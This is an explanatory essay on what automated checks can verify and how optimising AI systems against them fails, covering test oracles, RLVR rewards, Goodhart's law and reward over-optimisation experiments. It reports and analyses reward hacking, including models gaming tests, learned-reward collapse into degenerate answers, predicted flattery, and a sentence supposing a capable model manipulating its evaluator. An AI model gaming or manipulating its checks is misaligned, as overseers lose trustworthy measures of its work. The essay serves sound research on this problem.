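# What automated checks can verify, and what happens when AI systems are optimised against them

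## Automated checks and the properties they can decide

An automated check is a codified procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, or a score. Programmers have relied on them for decades. A type checker examines a program's source code for places where an operation would receive the wrong kind of data, such as a word instead of a number. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Format validators check files, and answer keys are used to check answers to exam questions. More recently, AI developers have used automated checks on language models, the AI systems that write text and code, both to measure how good a model is and to train it by rewarding the outputs that pass.

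An automated check decides whether an output has a property that somebody has written down. A specification is the written statement of what an output must satisfy, and a check may implement all or only part of it. The intended objective is what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. It usually includes more than the property being checked, or differs slightly from it, so an output can pass the check and still miss the intended objective.

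### Tasks, outputs, checks and optimisers

Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to make its billing program handle leap years. The request is the task, the edited code is the output and the company's test suite is the check. There is usually also an optimiser, which is any process that produces outputs and favours those that score well on the check.

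The simplest optimiser draws many samples from a model and keeps one that passes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that work similarly. FunSearch keeps a model's proposed programs only if they pass an automatic evaluator, and AlphaEvolve ranks successive programs by their test results. A coding agent instead edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, the computer scientist John Regehr (2026) recommends giving agents as many such checks as possible, because in his experience they cannot reliably do a good job on any aspect of a program that no check covers. Training goes furthest because it changes the model itself, making outputs like those that passed more likely. In every case the optimiser raises a measured proxy for the intended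 objective.

Economists and social scientists described how proxies fail long before language models existed. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording comes from a 1997 paper on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about social indicators. He wrote that the more an indicator counts in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. He gave the example of school achievement tests, which are informative under ordinary teaching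 but lose their value once scores become the goal of the teaching. These adages don't specify how fast a proxy fails or under what conditions. Formal models of proxy optimisation address those questions.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers call the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong the test oracle problem. In testing, an oracle is any procedure that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour. A check is an oracle in a fuller sense when people treat its result as settling whether an output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978. They note that researchers have spent decades on generating test inputs automatically, but have put much less effort into deciding whether the program then did the right thing.

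*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a leap-year function to illustrate the difficulty of judging a program's output. When a tester runs the function on 1900, it returns "false". That is correct, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but the oracle needs a source for that fact. The source may be a written rule, a second program, an earlier version of the same program, a person, or only what a language model absorbed in training. Just over half of the studies the paper reviewed reached verdicts without a specification, which leaves less to consult when somebody disputes the verdict.

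A tester can sometimes tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right answer. DevelopSense, a software-testing website, illustrates a point by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker with the example of cos(72). A result of 4.2 is wrong, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. A check on that range is partial, because it accepts wrong results that fall within the range, such as 0.5.

A test's expected value should come from outside the thing being tested. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, examined the tests of an air traffic control simulator, one of which measured the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop that an aircraft flies while it waits. A deliberate fault in a speed table, 200 knots in place of 230, shrank the loop by 24 per cent. The test allowed a deviation of only 6 per cent but still passed, because it computed the expected width with the simulator's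 own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed, so both widths shrank together. When Canedo took the expected width from published flight procedure instead, the test caught 8 more of the 46 artificial faults in that module. The figures come from one system and one author, but the mechanism is clear.

Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle *D* with an imaginary one, the ground truth *G*, that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if *D(a) ⇒ G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is right, and complete if *G(a) ⇒ D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything that is right. They write that test oracles cannot, in general, be both. A breach of soundness is a false acceptance, in which the check passes an output that fails the intended objective. A breach of completeness is a false rejection, in which the check fails an output that meets the objective. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*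 (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives the example of an oracle that rejects 1.3334 because the expected value is 1⅓, in an application where that accuracy is adequate.

A check can wrongly accept or reject an answer because of a verifier error or a specification error. A verifier error is a wrong verdict on the check's own criterion. For example, if the criterion is "equal in value to one half" and the program compares characters, it will reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A specification error is a mistake in the criterion itself. If somebody writes the leap-year rule as "divisible by four", a program can apply the rule correctly and still accept 1900 as a leap year. Debugging the program will not fix this, because the mistake is in the rule.

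*G* is an idealisation. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) says it is unreasonable to assume a single ground truth for a software system, because one engineer or user may disagree with another about what behaviour is correct. An acceptance of the billing program can therefore be false for the accountant who uses it and true for the engineer who wrote it.

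### Verdicts as rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the training method that relies most on automated checks. A program checks each output, and the result is the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises the method in three steps: sample a completion, verify it, and update the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a published training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

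The policy, which is the model in training seen as a rule for producing outputs, writes a group of *G* responses to one prompt (here *G* is just a number). A program extracts each final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs each piece of code against tests, and gives response *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then computes an advantage for each response:

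$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean; the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the policy writes eight responses and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Because the formula doesn't include the intended objective, a false acceptance among the two passing responses gets the same 1.73 as a correct response.

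Some accounts treat this as a minor problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each field that suits RLVR with a check: symbolic algebra or a proof assistant for mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checking for logic, database lookup for factual questions, and the result for games. The older approach trains a second model to predict human approval and uses its predictions as the reward. According to the guide, RLVR's main advantage is that it has no such reward model to make errors, and the only failure left is an output that passes the check without being correct.

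That remaining failure is common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks for such training, which found that 25 to 28.5 per cent of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. The guide also leaves out false rejections. Gupta and Joshi found these to be the usual error of rule-based programs that compare final answers, whereas test suites mostly err by accepting wrong code.

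False acceptances are also harder to notice than false rejections, because a wrong answer marked right looks like success. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the observations available during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are in general insufficient to detect accepted errors. They use extra feedback about correctness from audits to reduce these errors.

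### Oracle strength

One check is stronger than another if it accepts only outputs that the other accepts, and fewer of them. Staats and colleagues define this relation for oracles under the name of power. For a program *p* and a set of tests *TS*, oracle *o₁* is more powerful than *o₂* if

$$\forall t \in TS:\; o_1(t,p) \Rightarrow o_2(t,p) \quad\text{and}\quad \exists t' \in TS:\; \neg o_1(t',p) \wedge o_2(t',p)$$

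In words, *o₂* passes every test run that *o₁* passes, and at least one that *o₁* fails. Adding a condition to a check cannot weaken it, because an output must still satisfy all the earlier conditions.

The order is only partial: for many pairs of checks, neither is stronger. Staats and colleagues construct a program of a few lines that writes a wrong constant to the variable *x* on one input and to the variable *y* on the other. An oracle that reads only *x* catches the fault on one input and misses it on the other, and an oracle that reads only *y* does the reverse. (The phrase "oracle strength" also has another use. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) it names a score that the researchers measure by planting faults in code, and any two test suites can be ranked by such a score.)

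The weakest possible check accepts everything. Real checks can come close to this, and *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) notes that a test may pass while capturing only trivial or irrelevant properties of the code. The strongest possible check rejects everything, so it never lets a wrong output through, but it is useless. A stronger check is therefore not necessarily more accurate. When a developer replaces a check with a stronger one, the outputs that newly fail may include correct ones as well as wrong ones, so false acceptances can only fall and false rejections can only rise. Staats and colleagues avoid the problem of false rejections by assuming oracles that never reject correct work, and they say that comparisons without this assumption would need a different approach.

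A stronger check catches more faults but may also reject more correct work, and how bad that trade is depends on the case. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compares five levels of checking on compilers that translate neural networks into machine-runnable code. A check that noticed only crashes flagged 31 test cases with real faults and raised no false alarms. (A false alarm is a false rejection, which bug-finders call a false positive because their "positive" result is the alarm.) Comparing numerical results between two ways of running the same network raised the count to 354, with three false alarms. The full set of checks found 539, with four false alarms. Compared with checking only for crashes, that is 508 more detections for four more false rejections, which is a good trade. Requiring every answer to have exactly three decimal places would also make a check stronger,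 but on most arithmetic homework it would reject correct work and catch almost nothing.

### A sorting function, checked three ways

A person asks for a function that sorts lists of integers. The weakest check worth having is a type check, which requires the function to take a list of integers and return a list of integers. It rejects a function that returns a word or a single number, but it accepts the identity function, which returns the list unchanged.

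The obvious fix is to require that the output be in order, with each number at least as large as the one before. The identity function then fails, since it returns [3, 1, 3] unchanged. But a function that always returns the empty list passes, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

So the check needs to confirm that the output has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If it didn't count repeats, a function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and pass.

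| Function | Type only | Type, in order | Type, in order, same elements and multiplicities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the list unchanged | accept | reject | reject |
| Always returns the empty list | accept | accept | reject |
| Sorts and drops repeats | accept | accept | reject |
| Sorts | accept | accept | accept |

Only correct sorting satisfies all three conditions. A given collection of numbers has exactly one ascending order, so the conditions fix the output for every input, provided the function returns an output. Neither of the two added conditions is enough alone. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies "same elements and multiplicities", and a function that always returns an empty list satisfies "in order".

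Regehr found the same pattern in real compiler work. He asked a coding agent to write transfer functions, small routines a compiler uses to work out what must be true of a value while a program runs. A transfer function is sound if it never produces false information, and precise if it produces as much information as it can. An empty routine produces none, so it is sound and fast. A precise routine is easy to write if it doesn't have to be sound. Regehr gave the agent tools that measured both soundness and precision, and it wrote better transfer functions than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's earlier work.

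A function can pass even the complete sorting check and still be very slow or unreadable. It may try every possible ordering until it finds one that is ascending, and twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings. A time limit would rule out the slow function, but Regehr knows of no good automatic check for architecture or maintainability, and he doubts that the existing metrics for modularity would help an agent. An agent once gave him the code he had asked for along with an elaborate mechanism for coordinating parallel threads, in software that runs on a single thread. Tests of the program's results would not detect that the mechanism was unnecessary. The sorting check also cannot establish that sorting was the right thing to ask for. If the numbers are meter readings in the order they arrived, sorting them destroys the only record of when each one came in.

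### Why codified checks lean towards form

Sorting is easy to check because the input and output together contain everything the check needs. Fewer properties can be checked this way in a letter from a clinic explaining to a patient why he should stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. Using only the characters on the page, a program can count the words, confirm that the file is valid JSON (a common format for structured data) and confirm that the text contains at least two citations. Other properties depend on facts outside the text. Whether the letter is relevant depends on its purpose, perhaps to help the patient with a decision he has to make this week. Whether it explains anything depends on the reader, since a surgeon may follow a paragraph that confuses the patient. Whether it is true depends on the drug, the clinical trials and how well the patient's kidneys work.

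Word count depends only on the text, but whether a text explains something, is relevant or is true depends on other things too. If two readers get the same letter and only one understands it, the correct verdict on whether it explains its subject is yes for one reader and no for the other. A program that receives only the text must return the same verdict for both, so it will be wrong about one of them, however well it is written. Similarly, a text can be relevant to one purpose but not another, or true of one patient but not another. A program that receives only the text can therefore decide only properties of its form.

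Developers can also give the check a record of facts outside the text, such as an answer key, a database or a written description of the patient. Each addition lets the check decide more, but it only decides whether the output agrees with the record, which may be wrong, out of date or incomplete. A one-line record is often enough for a school mathematics problem, but it is hard to say what a sufficient record would contain for the clinic's letter. Gupta and Joshi note that as RLVR spreads into medicine, science and open-ended writing, verification comes to rely on written scoring criteria and on language models as judges, where both the criteria and the verdicts can be wrong.

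Among the properties that a program could decide, developers also favour those it can decide quickly and with the same result every time, because optimisation requires a great many verdicts. Regehr's ideal check is fast, deterministic and easy to run locally. Human judgment is slow, and Barr and colleagues treat the effort it takes as a research problem in its own right.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules to validate V3's answers wherever it could, because rules resist manipulation, and used a learned model for the rest, including creative writing. The report on its next model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic. The model had to put its final mathematical answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could verify it. The developers thus adapted the task to the check, since people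 who ask mathematics questions don't need a boxed answer. A separate reward for correct formatting carried the same weight as the reward for accuracy.

### Rice's theorem

Checks on programs face a further limit, even when they have the complete text and a perfect specification. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no check can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code's text, such as whether it contains the word *while*, which any text editor can decide.

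No checker can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a program *t* that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then sorts its own list by a method known to work. *t* sorts correctly if *a* stops on *i*, and never reaches the sorting step if *a* runs for ever. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on *t* to tell whether *a* stops on *i*, which no procedure can decide for all programs and inputs.

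The theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Programmers can still prove that a particular sorting function is correct, and they do prove such things. An automated check can also be useful without giving the right answer for every program.

Type checkers give up completeness. They analyse code without running it and reject any program that their rules cannot show to be free of type errors. For example, an expression that returns the number 5 if 1 + 1 = 2 and the word "five" otherwise will always return a number. The type checkers of languages such as Haskell and OCaml still reject it, because the two branches have different types and the rules do not take into account which branch will run. In exchange for rejecting some correct programs, the checker always finishes, and its guarantee covers every input.

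Testing gives up soundness, because running a program on some inputs provides good evidence about those inputs but no certainty about the others. There are about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> lists of ten 32-bit integers, so nobody can try them all, and a function that sorts every list except those containing the number 7,041 will pass almost any test suite. A developer can avoid this limitation by requiring a proof of correctness along with the program. A machine can check a proof even when it could not have found one, but somebody has to write the proof.

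The problem with the clinic's letter is missing information, which Rice's theorem doesn't explain because it is about the limits of computation. Unlimited computing power would settle whether the sorting function works, but it still wouldn't show who will read the letter.

### Where form is the objective

A bias towards form does no harm when form is what the person wanted. If one program passes data to another that will crash on a missing bracket, producing a valid file is a large part of the goal. Writing a parser, a program that turns text into a structure other programs can use, is similar. For HTML, the language of web pages, a published standard specifies how to parse a page, regardless of who reads it or why.

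This makes parsers unusually well suited to an agent working in an edit-and-test loop. Regehr describes JustHTML, an HTML parser in Python that a coding agent built against a large existing test suite. He says the parser was effectively "tested into existence" and calls the overall result impressive. But the agent also got stuck with a poor software architecture, which the suite did not test for, and the human author had to guide it through the restructuring.

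## Why optimisation moves effort to what is checked

The agent that built JustHTML passed its tests but got stuck with a poor architecture, which no test measured. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general model of this pattern, in which a principal wants several things done and an agent does the work and responds to whatever the principal measures and rewards. They proved that the agent moves effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Checks can also mislead when people use them to choose among finished outputs, even if nobody changes how they work.

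### Dividing a day's work

Suppose a programmer has one day to work on a piece of software. She spends a share *c* of the day on passing the tests, which her employer checks, and a share *u* on making the code easy to maintain, which nobody checks. The software is worth √*c* + √*u*. The square roots give each quality diminishing returns, so the first hour spent on it adds more value than the last.

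An even split gives the maximum, √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. If her pay depends only on √*c*, she earns the most by spending the whole day on the tests, and the software is then worth 1.00, which is 29 per cent less for the same hours of work.

Most people care somewhat about work that nobody checks. If the programmer maximises √*c* + 0.5√*u*, she divides the day so that one more minute would add the same amount to that total whichever quality she spent it on:

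$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{c}} = \frac{0.5}{2\sqrt{u}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \frac{c}{4}$$

She therefore spends 0.8 of the day on the tests and 0.2 on maintainability, and the software is worth 0.89 + 0.45, or 1.34. Even a weak concern for maintainability, the unchecked quality, recovers most of the loss.

| What the programmer maximises | Share on tests | Share on maintainability | Value of the software |
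|---|---|---|---|
| √*c* + √*u* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| √*c* + 0.5√*u* | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| √*c* + 0.1√*u* | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| √*c* | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

More time doesn't solve the problem. If she has two days and is paid only for passing tests, she produces software worth 1.41, whereas splitting her time evenly would give 2.00. But an incomplete check can still be worth having if it makes people work more. A programmer who would otherwise spend a quarter of a day on the job, split evenly, would produce software worth only 0.71, so paying her to spend a full day on passing tests is an improvement.

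In this example, neglect does limited damage because maintainability can't fall below zero. The damage can be much worse if the agent can raise the score by using up something valuable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under suitable assumptions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some relevant features can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad.

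### The finite-evaluation theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI systems. They start from five axioms:

1. Quality has several dimensions, so it takes *N* ≥ 2 numbers to describe how good an output is.
2. Evaluation is finite. It reduces the *N* numbers to *K* numbers, with *K* < *N*.
3. Optimisation works, meaning that the agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
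4. Resources are finite, so effort across all dimensions adds up to at most some budget *B*.
5. Tools interact. An agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs that affect each other.

The principal gives dimension *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the evaluation gives each checked dimension a weight *r<sub>i</sub>*. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then behaves as if it gave each dimension this weight:

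$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation checks } i \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Wang and Huang prove that every unchecked dimension gets no more effort than it would under the best allocation, and normally less. They conclude that the total value is lower too. Their distortion index, *D<sub>i</sub>* = *w̃<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>i</sub>*, compares the weight the agent acts on with the weight the principal would choose. For the programmer who maximises √*c* + 0.5√*u*, λ is 0.5 and all the other weights are 1, so her index is 1 for tests and 0.5 for maintainability.

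The index could be useful because developers can often compute, before deploying a model, how strongly a learned reward responds to each quality. For example, if a reward model learned from people who prefer pleasing answers, user satisfaction may have a higher index than factual accuracy, and Wang and Huang would predict flattery.

However, the index is only useful for comparing dimensions. The programmer's case contradicts the paper's claim that a checked dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. If her employer gives tests a weight of 0.5 and λ stays at 0.5, the index is 0.75 for tests and 0.5 for maintainability. She then spends 69 per cent of her day on tests, well over the ideal half, because only the ratio of the two indices affects how she divides the day.

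The first and fourth axioms make the qualities compete for effort, and the third ensures that the agent responds to the reward. The proof doesn't use the fifth. The second isn't enough to guarantee the result, though it appears to be the crucial axiom. If an employer pays according to √*c* + √*u*, the payment satisfies the second axiom because it reduces two dimensions to one, but the programmer still chooses the ideal even split.

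The conclusion depends on Wang and Huang's assumption that the evaluation gives some valued dimensions no weight. They discuss the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single score lets the agent optimise in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it is the direction in which value increases. For that, the score must respond to everything of value in the right proportions, however many numbers it contains. The loss also requires that the unchecked quality deserve some effort. If the best plan is to spend the whole day on tests, rewarding only tests causes no loss.

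Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom for a separate claim, that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as agents gain tools. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and developers can check five dimensions per tool. With 10 tools they can cover 50 of 55 dimensions, or 91 per cent. With 100 tools they can cover 500 of 5,050, or 10 per cent. These percentages give trivial and vital interactions equal weight. They also depend on each dimension needing a separate check, but a test of the finished job can reveal faults in many interactions at once. Wang and Huang propose testing whether the same model does worse on unevaluated qualities when it has more tools, but they report no such experiment.

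### Which outputs get through

A check can also mislead when the model's effort stays the same and somebody merely uses it to pick outputs. Let *p* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct. Let ρ⁺ be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, and ρ⁻ the false-rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Among all outputs, a share *p*(1 − ρ⁻) is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)ρ⁺ is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

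$$\frac{p(1-\rho^-)}{p(1-\rho^-)+(1-p)\rho^+}$$

Suppose a check accepts 5 per cent of wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one. If a model writes 1,000 answers to a fairly easy question and 500 are correct, the check accepts those 500 and 25 of the wrong ones, so 95 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. On a hard question, only 10 of the 1,000 may be correct. The check accepts those 10 and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 17 per cent of the accepted answers are correct.

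| False-acceptance rate | Half of outputs correct | 10% correct | 1% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Acceptance by this check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − ρ⁻)/ρ⁺, which is 20. Odds of 1 to 1 become 20 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 20 to 99. People may trust a check because it worked well on easy tasks, then use it on tasks where most of what it accepts is wrong.

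False rejections matter much less if the check never accepts wrong outputs (ρ⁺ = 0), because they then only mean that the model needs more attempts.

### Why trying again doesn't help

Letting a model retry a hard question until the check accepts an answer makes it likelier that some answer passes, but it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be correct. With the 5 per cent check and a model that is right 1 per cent of the time, it takes about 17 attempts on average to get an accepted answer, which has only a 17 per cent chance of being correct. Each attempt is independent, so earlier rejections don't change that chance.

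Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on programming tasks. They had models of different strengths write many solutions, used the original tests of two benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP) to accept or reject them, and then ran much larger sets of tests on the accepted ones. Accepted solutions from weaker models failed the larger sets more often. Several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts this pattern, because a weaker model has a lower *p*. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. For example, one solution that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

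They also found that the share of wrong solutions among those accepted rises with the number of attempts allowed. This happens because the tasks differ in difficulty, and it is consistent with each draw being independent. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the model, with *p* = 0.5, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.01, and the check accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers. After one attempt per task, most accepted answers are to easy tasks, and 13 per cent of all accepted answers are wrong. After unlimited attempts, every hard task has an accepted answer too, and the share that are wrong rises to 44 per cent.

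So stopping early can be best, even when attempts are free. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted answer is worth having only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be correct. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. At higher ratios it could be zero. The wrong solutions accumulated much faster for some models than for others, and they could not explain why.

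When a check returns a score, a developer can raise the score required to pass instead of generating more attempts. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can improve accuracy, but often only up to a limit. The limit depends on how often the model is right and how much more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. If a correct answer is 20 times more likely to get them and the model is right 1 per cent of the time, accuracy levels off at about 17 per cent. Picking the best-scoring answer from an ever larger batch leads to the same limit. Accuracy can reach 100 per cent only if all, or nearly all, of the highest scores go to correct answers.

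Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever the accuracy over a limited number of attempts, later accuracy can generally still turn out to be perfect or zero. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, using a small or a large language model as the check gave equally good results when there were few attempts, but a clear gap opened as the number grew.

The same limit may apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy comes to produce only the original model's accepted outputs, in their original proportions. The formula then gives the trained model's accuracy. Real training can change these proportions by favouring some accepted outputs over others that earn the same reward.

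### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The selection formula applies to checks that return a verdict, but many proxies are scores that an optimiser can keep raising. Goodhart's law covers several ways these scores fail. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

**Regressional** failure happens because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not as good as their height suggests, because other things matter too. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) calculates the size of this effect when scores and true quality both follow a bell curve. The winner's expected quality equals its expected score multiplied by the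 correlation, with both measured in standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, selection gains half as much quality as it would with a perfect check. Expected quality still rises as selection gets stronger, so the remedy is to expect less from a high score.

**Extremal** failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

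**Causal** failure happens when raising the proxy does not advance the goal, even though the two are usually correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a learned reward may favour length. A model that optimises this reward will write longer answers without making them more informative.

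**Adversarial** failure happens when somebody deliberately games the proxy. A basketball player who knows that the coach picks players by height can put lifts in his shoes. A sufficiently capable model could likewise manipulate the check used to evaluate it.

These failures need different responses. Discounting high scores helps with regressional failure, but it won't stop a model from writing longer answers or make a very tall man who needs leg braces to walk any better at basketball.

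### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any proxy is safe to optimise, however it is optimised. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher on it than another but achieve a worse true result. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score can never make the true result worse.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 point each. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses rooms at random, because no choice that scores higher is worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

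A reward that ignores small differences in value can also be unhackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but is worth less (2.5 against 3).

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic one time in ten has an expected score of 0.1 and does 0.1 points of good on average. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but does 1 point of good. The proxy is now hackable, because the robot with the higher score does less good.

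Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy along with every small adjustment to its probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies as the true reward does. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't avoid the problem. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

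According to an earlier theorem, a finite list of policies always has a useful unhackable proxy if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. The condition fails when there are only two policies, because any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts, the expected numbers of times they take each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. The finite case describes language models poorly, because they sample words at random and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps.

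*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition rules out every proxy except a rescaled version of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no optimiser would encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, even though such a policy would score badly on dishes and do enormous good. A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022, in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward caused hacking in five of nine settings.

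### Over-optimisation curves

Experiments can help show how far models can be optimised against a flawed proxy before their true quality falls. In their 2022 paper on scaling laws, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised models against a learned reward and tracked a separate "gold" score that represented true quality. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. The researchers did not expect adversarial failure from models this weak, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones, so the results are best read as describing the models of that time.

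Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the rise and fall in a small simulation. Each task had a hidden program made of four simple steps, such as "add one" or "square". A candidate program's true quality was the share of eight inputs for which it gave the right output. One check ran the program and measured that share. The other, trained on 1,000 examples, predicted the share from which steps the program contained and which pairs of steps were adjacent.

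With one random candidate per task, average quality was 0.079 under either check. Using the execution check to pick the best of 2,048 candidates raised quality to 0.831. With the learned check, scores kept rising as candidates were added, but true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, only slightly better than choosing at random. The execution check was bound to succeed because quality was defined by running the program on the same eight inputs, whereas a real test suite can omit inputs that matter.

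The fall did not recur in their larger simulation, which had about ten billion possible programs. With a weak learned check, quality levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could be chance. With a stronger learned check, quality kept rising, from 0.056 to 0.357. Both fell further behind the execution check as the number of candidates grew. A learned check can therefore waste more and more of the search without making the results worse.

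In tests with real language models, the results also depended on the strength of the check. Two models judged candidate code solutions without running them. The weaker model's choices had 84 per cent of the quality of the best solution available when there were two candidates, and 73 per cent when there were 32. The stronger model's figure fell only from 86 to 82 per cent, which could be chance.

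Reddy M and Karmakar saw a much larger collapse in training. They trained a small model on short Python tasks for 400 steps, with a fixed learned check as the reward. The check's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the score from running the tests peaked at 0.62 and ended at 0.06. By then the model was writing very short, degenerate answers. When the test score was itself the reward, it also fell, from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46. Some of the decline may therefore be instability or noise unrelated to the learned check, and the reported results come from one run per condition.

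### When a proxy survives pressure

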